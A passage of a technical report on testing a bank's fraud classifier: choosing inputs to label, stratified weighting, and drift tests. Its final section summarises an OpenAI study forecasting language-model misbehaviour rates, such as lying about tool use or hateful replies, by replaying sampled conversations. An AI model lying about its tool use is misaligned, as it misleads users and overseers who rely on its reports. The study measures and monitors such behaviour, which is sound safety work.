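DSA's results are weak evidence for the distance rule because its score also rises near the boundary between classes. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA), which is high where training activations are sparse, comes closer to measuring distance alone. The table gives the average number of errors per 125 labels, calculated from the results that Zhang and colleagues report for each setting. It leaves out the corrupted digits.

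| Data | Random | LSA | DeepGini | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (6 settings) | 14.1 | 14.5 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Android apps (7 settings) | 5.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 112.8 |
| Film reviews (8 settings) | 25.7 | 19.8 | 63.7 | 115.6 |

Averaged over all 21 settings, selecting surprising inputs with LSA found 16.5 errors, against 15.6 for random sampling, but the results varied widely between datasets. On Android apps, LSA found 2.6 times as many errors as random sampling, with the largest gain on a mixture that included apps from another collection. On film reviews, it did well only when half of the reviews were corrupted, finding 72 errors against 35. In the other seven review settings, it found half as many as random sampling. A review full of extravagant praise may produce unusual activations and still be very easy to classify.

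LSA's estimates of accuracy were also worse than random sampling's, and in classification they were off by about 8 points on average. In the steering settings, LSA found 45 errors and random sampling found 38. The results suggest that distance helps when the unusual inputs are also difficult, which testers cannot know without labelling some of them.

### Why studies disagree about DSA

An earlier comparison put DSA well behind the uncertainty scores. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, tested 39 rules on digits, pictures of clothes, small colour photographs and film reviews. They used an ordinary and a partly corrupted test set for each, and trained 100 models per task to allow for chance differences in training. Every rule ranked the whole test set, and they scored the ranking by its average percentage of faults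 detected (APFD):

APFD = 1 − (sum of the errors' positions) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

Here *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the number of errors. If two of ten inputs are errors and a rule ranks them first and fourth, the APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20, or 80%. A random order gives about 50%.

DeepGini scored higher than DSA on all eight test sets. DeepGini and 1 minus the highest probability both averaged 78% over the eight, compared with 70% for DSA, 66% for Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class and 61% for LSA. Mahalanobis distance was better than a random order on every test set, but scored only 53% on the corrupted colour photographs.

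The disagreement may arise because APFD covers the whole ranking, while Zhang and colleagues counted errors only among the first 50 to 200 inputs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are errors. Rule A puts 50 errors at the very top and scatters the rest at random, while rule B spreads all 100 evenly over the first 200 places. Rule B has the higher APFD, 90% against about 73%, but a tester who could label only 50 inputs would find 50 errors with rule A and 25 with rule B. DSA could similarly be excellent at the top of the ranking and mediocre below it.

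*MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) avoided APFD for this reason and instead counted errors at budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of each test set, or 100 to 1,000 images. It tested 68 image classifiers that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a small amount of new data) to handle damaged images. The detailed results for moderate damage compare ten existing rules across 92 combinations of model and budget, and DSA, LSA and Mahalanobis distance were never the best. Small budgets alone are therefore unlikely to explain why DSA did so well in the 2026 study.

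Adversarial examples do not explain the difference in results either. Weiss and Tonella used corrupted inputs instead, because a model's output for an adversarial example is usually uncertain between two classes, which gives uncertainty scores an unfair advantage. The 2026 study included adversarial examples, which should have favoured DeepGini over DSA.

The studies may calculate DSA differently. DSA depends on the choice of layer, and both studies in which it did less well used the faster code of Weiss and colleagues or a version of it, so they are not fully independent on this point. The 2026 results are also surprisingly good. A film review has only two possible labels, and the model misclassified about 96% of the unaltered reviews that DSA selected, so reversing its answers on those reviews would have made about 96% of them correct. The model misclassified about half of DeepGini's selections,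 as one would expect when it is undecided between two labels. A program that calculated DSA from the correct label instead of the predicted one would produce results like these, because a misclassified input tends to lie far from its correct class and close to another. This is only a possibility, but until a check of the code settles it, the bank should not expect 105 errors from 125 labels.

### Learning where a fine-tuned model fails

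The strongest existing rules in the study by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used more information than distance or the output probabilities alone. The rule that was most often best, in 43 of the 92 combinations, trained five more copies of the model and counted how many predicted a different class. DATIS was best in another 27. It checks whether an input's nearest training examples support the model's answer, giving closer examples more weight. Its score is the support for the strongest other class divided by the support for the predicted class. Suppose genuine payments hold 60% of the weight among a payment's neighbours and frauds hold 40%. The score is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 if the classifier calls the payment genuine, and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 if it calls the payment a fraud.

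DATIS uses distances to score inputs, but being far from the training data does not in itself raise an input's score. Its weights fall exponentially with squared distance, and adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the score unchanged. The method resembles the earlier suggestion that the bank look for payments whose neighbours include both frauds and genuine purchases.

The study's own method, MetaSel, compares the fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning. When their outputs differ, fine-tuning has moved the boundary between classes, and the fine-tuned model's answer is more likely to be wrong. A small network trained on labelled examples estimates the probability of error from these differences and two scores for how unusual the input is.

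MetaSel matched or beat all ten existing rules in the 92 combinations, with three ties. On average it closed about 30% of the gap between the best existing rule and a perfect selection. If the best existing rule found 80 of a possible 100 errors, MetaSel would typically find about 86. The method needs the earlier model and several thousand labelled examples from the new conditions. A bank could therefore try it after fine-tuning a vendor's fraud model on its own labelled payments, but not if it had only a single model. The study tested MetaSel only on artificially damaged images.

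### Separating the score from the way of using it

Most of the comparisons so far rank inputs by a score and select those at the top. Asgari and colleagues instead combined seven scores with 12 ways of using them to select inputs, and also tested simple random sampling. Some of the 12 give inputs with higher scores a greater chance of selection, and others divide the inputs into groups by score and sample from each group. The study covered 17 language models fine-tuned to classify code, with tasks that involved finding duplicated code, security vulnerabilities and technical debt, which is code that its developers admit needs improvement. They repeated every selection 30 times.

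The table shows the median number of errors found with 200 labels. Except for random sampling, each figure comes from the best-performing way of using the score, so it is somewhat inflated.

| Task | Random | Uncertainty score | DSA | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated code | 41 | 92 | 97 | 85 |
| Technical debt | 80 | 103 | 126 | 108 |
| Vulnerabilities | 77 | 95 | 82 | 80 |

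Mahalanobis distance did well on two of the three tasks and beat every uncertainty score on technical debt, but it was hardly better than random sampling on vulnerabilities. When Asgari and colleagues ranked the scores over all tasks, models and budgets, the margin and the highest probability ranked first, with DSA close behind and the other two surprise scores lower. DSA was also less consistent on duplicated code. The gap between the quarter of results with the most errors and the quarter with the fewest was 78 errors for DSA's best result, compared with 8 for the best uncertainty score.

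In these tasks, 20% to 40% of randomly selected inputs already produced errors, so no rule could find much more than five times as many. Fraud classifiers make errors on a far smaller share of payments, so a good score could improve more on random selection, but filling a test set with errors is also much harder.

Uncertainty scores also take very little time to compute. Once the model has processed the inputs, scoring a million of them at the study's median speeds would take about eight seconds for uncertainty and 52 minutes for surprise. Either costs little compared with an hour of a security analyst's time.

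The study also shows that selecting many errors need not ruin the accuracy estimate. One of the rules, DeepEST, selects inputs with unequal probabilities and corrects the estimate for this. It found up to twice as many errors as random sampling, and its accuracy estimates were typically off by 5 to 10 points. Zhang and colleagues reported DeepEST estimates that were off by 23 points in classification, apparently because they left out the correction. For one digit classifier, 38 of 125 selected inputs were errors, or 30%, while the true error rate was 5%. The reported estimate was off by 25.6 points, about what the uncorrected rate gives.

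The best estimates came from two rules that Asgari and colleagues borrowed from the literature on sampling and clustering. Both rules divide the inputs into groups with similar scores and draw randomly from each group. With DSA as the score, one of them reduced the typical estimation error on the technical debt task from 3.4 points to 2.1. Random sampling would need roughly two and a half times as many labels for the same improvement. The gains were smaller on the other tasks, and the two rules found about as many model errors as random sampling.

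Correction can also go badly wrong when the selection probabilities are very uneven, because a single input with a very small chance of selection receives a very large weight and can dominate the estimate. With DeepGini, one rule with very uneven probabilities gave an estimate of accuracy on duplicated code that was off by 35 points. Another rule, pivotal sampling, was off by 12 to 33 points, but its results are hard to interpret because the implementation may be faulty. As described, it should give inputs nearly the same chances of selection as a simpler rule in the study, and so find about as many errors. With DSA on duplicated code, it found 22 errors and the simpler rule found 58.

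### One test set for both purposes

Testers can look for failures among distant inputs and still estimate the overall error rate if they sample from groups, or strata, and record each input's inclusion probability. Suppose 95% of the bank's payments are near the training data and the classifier gets 2% of them wrong, while the other 5% are distant and it gets 20% wrong. The true error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

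The testers draw 100 payments at random from each stratum. On average, they find two errors among the near payments and 20 among the distant ones. The raw error rate is 22/200, or 11%, which is nearly four times the true rate. To correct it, they multiply each stratum's error rate by its share of all payments and add the products, which gives 0.95 × 2/100 + 0.05 × 20/100 = 2.9%.

Inclusion probabilities give the same answer and also work for more complicated designs. With seven million payments a week, a near payment has a 1 in 66,500 chance of selection and a distant one has a 1 in 3,500 chance. Each error therefore stands for 66,500 or 3,500 errors. The total is 2 × 66,500 + 20 × 3,500 = 203,000 errors, or 2.9% of seven million. In general, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the error rate is

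(1/N) Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where N is the number of payments, πᵢ is the inclusion probability of a selected payment, and yᵢ is 1 if the classifier got it wrong and 0 otherwise. When the probabilities are very uneven, testers can divide by the sum of the weights 1/πᵢ instead of by N. This version, the Hájek estimator, has a small bias but usually varies less.

How the testers split the labels between strata determines how much precision they give up to find more errors. The table shows the options for 200 labels. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the weighted estimate.

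| Near payments | Distant payments | Errors found on average | Raw error rate | Standard error of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 10 | 5.8 | 2.9% | 1.15 points |
| 174 | 26 | 8.7 | 4.3% | 1.08 points |
| 100 | 100 | 22 | 11% | 1.34 points |
| 50 | 150 | 31 | 15.5% | 1.89 points |
| 0 | 200 | 40 | 20% | No estimate possible |

The Neyman allocation in the second row is the most precise. It gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. The even split finds two and a half times as many errors and is only slightly less precise. A simple random sample of 200 would find 5.8 errors on average, with a standard error of 1.19 points, so the even split also loses little precision compared with random sampling.

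The last row shows the hard cut-off, which weighting cannot correct because near payments have no chance of selection. If the classifier made no errors on near payments, its overall error rate would be 1%. If it got 10% of them wrong, the overall rate would be 10.5%. The 200 distant payments would look the same in both cases, so the testers could not tell the cases apart even by labelling more distant payments.

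A cut-off does no harm if every other payment keeps some chance of selection. Each week, the testers could label the 50 payments with the highest uncertainty scores, a random sample of 50 distant payments about which the classifier is confident, and 100 payments drawn at random from the rest. The first 50 have an inclusion probability of 1, so each has a weight of 1. The weights for payments sampled from the other two groups depend on the size of each group that week. This plan uses the uncertainty scores where they have the better record and keeps some labels for finding confident errors on unfamiliar payments, which those scores miss. The testers must fix the groups before they see any labels, and save the size of each group along with the selected payments.

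Weighting removes the bias but does not make rare errors easier to measure. If the classifier gets only 0.1% of near payments wrong, as in the bank's earlier example, a weekly sample of 100 near payments will contain no errors in about nine weeks out of ten. In those weeks, near payments will add nothing to the estimate. Over a year, the testers would label 5,200 near payments and find about five errors, enough for a rough estimate if the classifier and the traffic have not changed much.

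## Drift detection: tests on batches of inputs

A batch of production inputs can differ clearly from the training data even if hardly any single input looks unusual. Suppose one feature is normally distributed and its mean increases by 0.2 standard deviations. The share of inputs more than two standard deviations from the old mean rises from 4.6% to 5.0%, so a distance rule selects almost the same number. But if testers compare the means of 2,000 training inputs and 2,000 production inputs, the expected difference is 6.3 times its standard error, far more than chance would produce.

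A better score for single inputs would not help much. Sun and Lampert's *KS(conf)* cites a theorem that when a test judges inputs one at a time, its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions give to any set of inputs. In this example it is 0.08, so a test with 5% false alarms can catch at most 13% of the shifted inputs. Testers who use batches can raise the detection rate without adding false alarms by making the batches larger.

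Tests on batches can also detect that a kind of input is missing. Sun and Lampert give the example of a supermarket where customers suddenly stop buying expensive products. Every remaining purchase is ordinary, so only the mix of purchases shows the change.

### Four ways to compare two samples

A two-sample test compares a sample of training data with a sample of production inputs. It returns a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. If the test uses the model's outputs or embeddings, the first sample should be data held out from training, as for distance cut-offs.

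The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one numeric feature. For every value *v*, it computes the share of each sample at or below *v*, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over v of |F_training(v) − F_production(v)|

If 50% of training payments and 42% of production payments are at most €40, and the gap between the two percentages is smaller at every other amount, D is 0.08. With 2,000 payments in each sample and a 5% false-alarm rate, the cut-off for D is about 0.043. The shift of 0.2 standard deviations also produces a gap of about 0.08, so the test would usually detect it.

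With many features, some will pass the cut-off by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features, which gives each test a rate of 0.05% when there are 100 features. The cut-off then rises to 0.064, still below 0.08. A larger weakness is that the test covers only one feature at a time. If people start using fuel cards in restaurants while the totals for each card type and merchant type stay the same, no single feature's distribution changes.

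For a categorical field, testers can use the chi-squared test. They count each level in both samples, work out the counts they would expect if the levels had the same shares in both, and add up

X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose 2,000 training payments include 1,400 by debit card, 500 by credit card and 100 by fuel card, and 2,000 production payments include 1,300, 560 and 140. The expected counts are 1,350, 530 and 120 in each sample, so X² is 13.8 and the p-value is about 0.001. A common rule of thumb is that each level should have at least five expected cases. Sun and Lampert ran the test on the predicted labels of image classifiers with 1,000 classes and got far more false alarms than intended, probably because most classes had fewer than five expected cases. The bank would therefore have to group its rare merchant types before running the test.

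Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a kernel, a similarity score that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, such as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ). Then

MMD² = average k within training + average k within production − 2 × average k between the samples

The averages within a sample leave out each input's similarity to itself. If nothing has changed, two inputs from different samples are on average as similar as two from the same sample, and MMD² is close to zero. For example, suppose σ is 1, the training inputs are 0 and 1, and the production inputs are 3 and 4. The similarity is 0.37 within each sample and averages 0.005 between them, so MMD² is 0.73.

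A permutation test shows whether that MMD² is large. Testers pool the inputs, relabel them at random as "training" or "production", and compute MMD² again. Four inputs can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two splits give −0.38 and −0.35. The real split has the highest MMD² of the three, so the p-value is 1/3, which is no evidence of a change. Larger samples can be split in many more ways, so testers try perhaps 999 random splits and compute the p-value by the same counting rule as a conformal p-value.

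MMD is slow on large samples because the number of pairs it compares grows with the square of the sample size. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by approximating the kernel with 200 random wave-shaped functions of each row and comparing each function's average between the two samples. In its test on 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, a computing cluster processed a batch of about 2.75 million rows in 2.7 seconds.

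Testers can also train a domain classifier to tell the two samples apart. They label training inputs 0 and production inputs 1, train the classifier on half of each sample, and measure its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time. For the shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the best possible accuracy is 54%. On 2,000 held-out inputs, that is 3.6 standard errors above 50%. A comparison of means gave 6.3 standard errors, partly because it could use all the data. But the domain classifier also scores individual inputs, and testers will need those scores when they choose which inputs to label.

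### Which combination detects shifts best

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared combinations of tests and representations. It simulated ten shifts in handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). These included three strengths of noise, three strengths of rotation, shifting and zooming, adversarial changes, and the removal of images from one class. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and the production samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each combination detected at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

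| Representation | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output probabilities | KS with Bonferroni | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| 32 numbers from an untrained network | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Raw pixels | KS with Bonferroni | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Model's predicted classes | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | Accuracy against 50% | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

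The model's output probabilities, which a deployed classifier already computes, were the best representation overall. The domain classifier did poorly with 100 images or fewer, which gave it little training data. Shifts that affected a small fraction of the images were hard to detect with every method. When 10% were affected, the best combination detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000.

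Pullu and colleagues repeated three of the comparisons, and their detection rates differed from the original ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They did not repeat the winning combination. The result may also apply less well to fraud detection, because each image classifier had ten output probabilities to test, while a fraud classifier has only one independent output.

Sun and Lampert had success testing a single output, the classifier's confidence in its top answer. Their method records the confidence on held-out images, then replaces each new confidence with its rank, the share of held-out values below it. If nothing has changed, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the method checks with a KS test. For a batch of *m* inputs and a false-alarm rate of α, the cut-off is about √[ln(2/α) / 2m], or 0.051 for 1,000 images and a 1% false-alarm rate.

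They applied this to five ImageNet classifiers, using photographs of ten kinds of animal the classifiers had not learned. For single photographs, low confidence separated the new animals from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.64. With batches of 1,000, the KS test detected every kind of animal every time. A simpler test for a fall in average confidence never detected the blue whales, bobcats, seals or sheep. The classifiers were more confident about the bobcats than about ordinary photographs, so a tester who labelled only uncertain inputs would have skipped most of the bobcats.

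### Newer tests for text and categorical data

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, count how often the nearest neighbours of training inputs are also training inputs. Let *n*₁ be the number of training inputs, *n* the size of both samples together, and *k* the number of neighbours. If nothing has changed, the expected count is

k n₁(n₁ − 1) / (n − 1)

With 250 inputs in each sample and one neighbour per input, this count is about 125. It rises towards 250 if production inputs move away from the training data.

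An older version of the test also counts production inputs whose neighbours come from production. In simulations with normally distributed data, this version almost completely failed to detect an increase in variance, while ASK-NN did better than every other test compared. The older version failed because, with many features, widely scattered production inputs are closer to the compact training sample than to one another. The count for training inputs therefore rises, the count for production inputs falls, and the two changes cancel. By the same reasoning, ASK-NN should miss production inputs that vary less than the training data, because they lower its count and it gives an alarm only when the count is high. The simulations did not cover that case, but testers could guard against it by running the test a second time with the samples swapped. For a change in the mean, MMD and a classical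 test of means did better than ASK-NN.

Zakharov and colleagues also compared the embeddings of research abstracts written by people with those of abstracts written by GPT-4. ASK-NN detected the difference with moderate sample sizes, but its formula gave a false-alarm rate that differed from the intended 5%. Random relabelling, as in the permutation test, corrected this.

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a test for categorical data that uses a probabilistic circuit, a density model that combines small distributions by adding and multiplying them. The circuits extend the Chow–Liu tree with unobserved variables. Each part of the circuit gives a probability for some of the fields, so every record becomes a list of probabilities. The test measures how far a batch's average list is from the average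 the circuit predicts. On five tabular datasets, with one class as training data and the others as shifts, it detected 4% of shifts from a single record, 72% from ten and 99% from 100. Another table in the paper, apparently for the same experimental design, gives 37% for ten records and 92% for 100, so the higher figures may be optimistic.

Its false-alarm rate on real data rose with the batch size, from 6.5% with ten records to 18% with 1,000, because larger batches also make the circuit's own errors detectable. The rate reached 82% on full-size images of digits. MMD had a false-alarm rate of 81% on the tables with 1,000 records, but it was comparing real records with artificial ones drawn from the circuit. The bank has real training data, so it would avoid most of this problem by comparing production payments with held-out ones.

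The choice of sample can also spoil a test. When Pullu and colleagues ran the KS test on each column at Trendyol, it raised an alarm for every batch. Two columns held identifiers with up to 5.9 million different values, and the testers had taken the first rows of each table instead of random ones. The identifiers alone produced a gap of about 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the change they were looking for. They have not yet established how much each cause contributed. Still, it is easy to leave out identifiers and draw rows at random as a precaution.

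### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

If the bank runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on a fresh batch every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation of a team that tests after each new observation, using all the data so far. After 81 such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm was 23%, whereas with 81 independent batches it would have been 98%.

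A fixed cut-off has a different problem. Many companies use the population stability index (PSI), which divides a field into bins and adds up

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

where *p* and *q* are a bin's shares of the training and production data. They often treat a PSI above 0.2 as drift, whatever the sample size. With ten bins and 50 production records, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days without any drift on census data with 14 fields. PSI gave an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and on almost none with 250 or more. In large samples the same cut-off misses real changes, since the shift of 0.2 standard deviations gives a PSI of at most 0.04.

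Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it. Even without the correction, the KS test had fewer than one false-alarm day in 30, although 14 independent tests at 5% should give about 15 such days. These results are therefore a poor guide to how the KS test would behave at the bank.

Sequential tests account for repeated testing. Ackerman and colleagues use a change point model, which splits the data collected so far at every possible time, compares the two parts, and keeps the largest difference. The cut-off rises over time so that the chance of a false alarm at each step stays fixed. This controls the average time between false alarms, but a false alarm will occur if the monitor runs long enough.

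A stricter method limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. It treats monitoring as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The testers start with a stake of 1 and, after each input, multiply it by a factor that averages at most 1 if the claim is true. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the formal result, Ville's inequality: if nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the testers give an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

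For example, the factor could be 1 + (*r* − 0.5), where *r* is the rank of a new payment's score among held-out scores. If nothing has changed, *r* averages about 0.5 and the factor about 1. If every new payment had a rank of 0.9, the stake would grow 1.4-fold with each payment and pass 20 after nine. The held-out scores should stay fixed. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that if new inputs are continually added to the comparison sample, inputs that arrive after a change soon look normal.

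The stake also shrinks during long periods without a change, because a finite held-out sample gives slightly wrong ranks and a valid bet must include a small penalty for this. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the stake among bets that start at different times, so that one of them starts just after the change with its share intact. They tested this on the uncertainty scores of an image classifier, with 1,000 held-out images. When damaged images followed 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method. They also proved that any method with this guarantee must take longer to detect later changes, with the delay growing roughly as the logarithm of the time before the change.

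The guarantees assume that the order of the inputs carries no information when nothing has changed. Real traffic often violates this assumption. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested one family of sequential detectors on data from real forecasting systems, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. At Trendyol, every test reacted to one batch that Pullu and colleagues had not changed, apparently because traffic varies over the day. Card payments also vary with weekends, paydays and holidays. Before relying on a monitor, the bank should run it on several past months without known problems and count the alarms. It could also compare each Saturday with earlier Saturdays.

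### From an alarm to a set of inputs

An alarm shows that a batch has changed, but the testers still have to choose which inputs to label. The domain classifier can help because its output gives the density ratio recommended earlier for finding what has changed. If *g(x)* is its estimated probability that an input comes from production, *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) derives from Bayes' rule that

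p_production(x) / p_training(x) = (n_training / n_production) × g(x) / [1 − g(x)]

The last fraction is the odds that the input comes from production. The sample sizes are the same for every input, so ranking inputs by these odds also ranks them by the density ratio.

With the faulty terminals that turned €40 into €4,000, about ten of 100,000 training payments and about six of 20,000 production payments are between €4,000 and €5,000. A good domain classifier therefore gives a payment in this range a 6/16 probability of coming from production, or odds of 0.6. Multiplying these odds by 100,000/20,000 gives a density ratio of 3, as in the earlier example.

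Counts this small are unreliable, and a test of the whole batch would miss a change that affects 0.02% of payments. But on a full day of a million payments, the testers would find about 300 in this range instead of 100, a difference too large to be due to chance. They can train the domain classifier on a manageable sample that includes extra payments from a small group of interest, if they correct for the extra payments. They can also take fewer payments from the larger of the two samples. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that this does not change the estimated ratio, as long as the formula uses the new sample sizes.

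Testers should rank only payments that the domain classifier did not learn from, because a flexible classifier can memorise its own examples and give them extreme odds. As with distance rules, they should set aside payments with levels that do not appear in the training data, because their density ratio is infinite.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to production, then checking the deployed model's accuracy on them. This is a quick way to find out whether a shift is harmful, but it has the same weaknesses as labelling only the farthest inputs.

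It is better to turn the ranking into groups. A small decision tree works well as the domain classifier, because each branch ends in a readable rule such as "amount above €4,000 at a restaurant". The KS and chi-squared tests can also point to the fields involved, since they give a p-value for each field, and the method of Bhumika K and colleagues shows which parts of the circuit, and so which fields, contributed most to the difference. The testers can then sample at random within each group, as in the stratified sampling described earlier. The table shows how the bank might divide its 200 labels among seven million weekly payments.

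| Group | Share in training | Share in production | Density ratio | Labels | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food delivery under €15 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 50 | 1 in 700 |
| Amounts from €4,000 to €5,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3 | 50 | 1 in 42 |
| Online games | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 50 | 1 in 4,200 |
| All other payments | 97.89% | 96.47% | 0.99 | 50 | 1 in 135,000 |

Ranking by density ratio alone would favour food delivery, but the growth in online games affects more payments. Games' share of all traffic rose by one percentage point, compared with 0.4 for food delivery. Sampling in every group covers both, and the testers can weight the results as before. The last row also gives some protection against failures unrelated to the alarm.

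### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

A statistically significant shift may do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. The drift tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers generally treat as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on them gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Labelling the domain classifier's top-ranked images indicated that this shift was harmless too.

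Large samples make alarms about harmless changes more likely. If the bank compares a million payments with a million training payments and the average amount has risen by 20 cents, with a standard deviation of €40, the difference is 3.5 standard errors. A tester should therefore look at the size of a change as well as its p-value, and label a few inputs from the affected groups before ordering a large test.

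A harmful change may also be too small to detect. In the earlier example of a fraud wave, fraud rises from 0.015% to 0.05% of payments with no new fraud methods. This changes the share of payments at or below any given amount by at most 0.035 percentage points. With a million payments in each sample, the KS test needs a gap of about 0.19 percentage points to detect a change, so it would almost certainly miss a wave that more than triples the number of frauds.

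Tests on inputs cannot detect concept drift if the distribution of inputs stays the same. They give alarms only at the false-alarm rate, just as they would if nothing had changed. Testing embeddings or confidence scores doesn't help, because the model computes these from the inputs. Pullu and colleagues used five families of artificial data in which the correct answers changed but the distribution of inputs was meant to stay the same. Tests on single input features detected nothing in four families, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a fault in how the data were made. When MMD was given the correct answers along with the inputs, it detected the change in all five.

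Testers therefore need fresh labels to detect such a change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the standard approach as running two-sample tests on the model's errors instead of its inputs. This can be slow. *What Changed?* (2026) compares two monitors that separate changes in inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and answers. On a simple artificial stream, the faster monitor reacted within 34 to 51 examples. The other made no false alarms and identified every type of change correctly, but needed 500 to 1,650 more examples.

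The bank's errors are much rarer. If the classifier's error rate doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, the testers would need to label roughly 4,000 randomly chosen payments to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% false-alarm rate. At 200 labels a week, that would take 20 weeks. Cardholders' disputes would probably reveal the change sooner if the additional errors were missed frauds that customers noticed. Random labelling matters most for errors that nobody disputes, such as genuine payments that the bank declined and the customer then made with another card.

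## Evidence from deployed systems

Few teams have published evidence on how their monitoring and selection methods perform in production. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported tests in live production. The most detailed evidence on selecting production inputs comes from OpenAI and is about random sampling rather than distance from the training data.

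### Replaying random conversations with a new model

Before releasing a language model, OpenAI tries to forecast how often the model will misbehave in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method they call deployment simulation:

1. They draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the rest.
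2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Another language model grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release.
4. Once the new model is in use, the same graders check a sample of its real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

Simple random sampling works here because the replies are easy to label in large numbers, though it is usually a poor way to find rare failures. If a misbehaviour occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies, a random sample of 200 replies contains 0.04 cases on average, and a sample of 200,000 contains 40. The bank cannot get labels this way because nobody can tell from a payment alone whether the card was stolen, whereas a grader can judge from a reply whether it is hateful.

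Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

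### How good the forecasts were

The main alternative was a set of production prompts that OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave. It covered nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so across three releases there were 27 cases in which both methods could predict whether a rate would rise or fall. The table shows how often each method was correct.

| Basis of the forecast | All cases | Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Rate changed less |
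|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 20 of 27 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
| Prompts that caused past failures | 16 of 27 | 7 of 13 | 9 of 14 |

Random conversations were better only when the change was large. Three of the rival's six misses in the middle column concerned extremist content, where its prompts produced no failures with any of the models and so could not indicate the direction of the change. Without those three cases, the score is nine of ten against the rival's seven of ten. Nine of the 13 cases also come from the forecasts made in hindsight.

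Developers don't know before a release which rates will change a lot, so they need to know how reliable a forecast of a large change is. The published rates show that the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of those 12.

The results were weaker for the size of the rates. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates were closer to the actual rates than those from the past-failure prompts for six of nine kinds of misbehaviour. They were closer than estimates that assumed no change from the previous model for 11 of 20 kinds, but their average score on the registered measure was no better. The simulation did better than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine.

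Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates over the three releases. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

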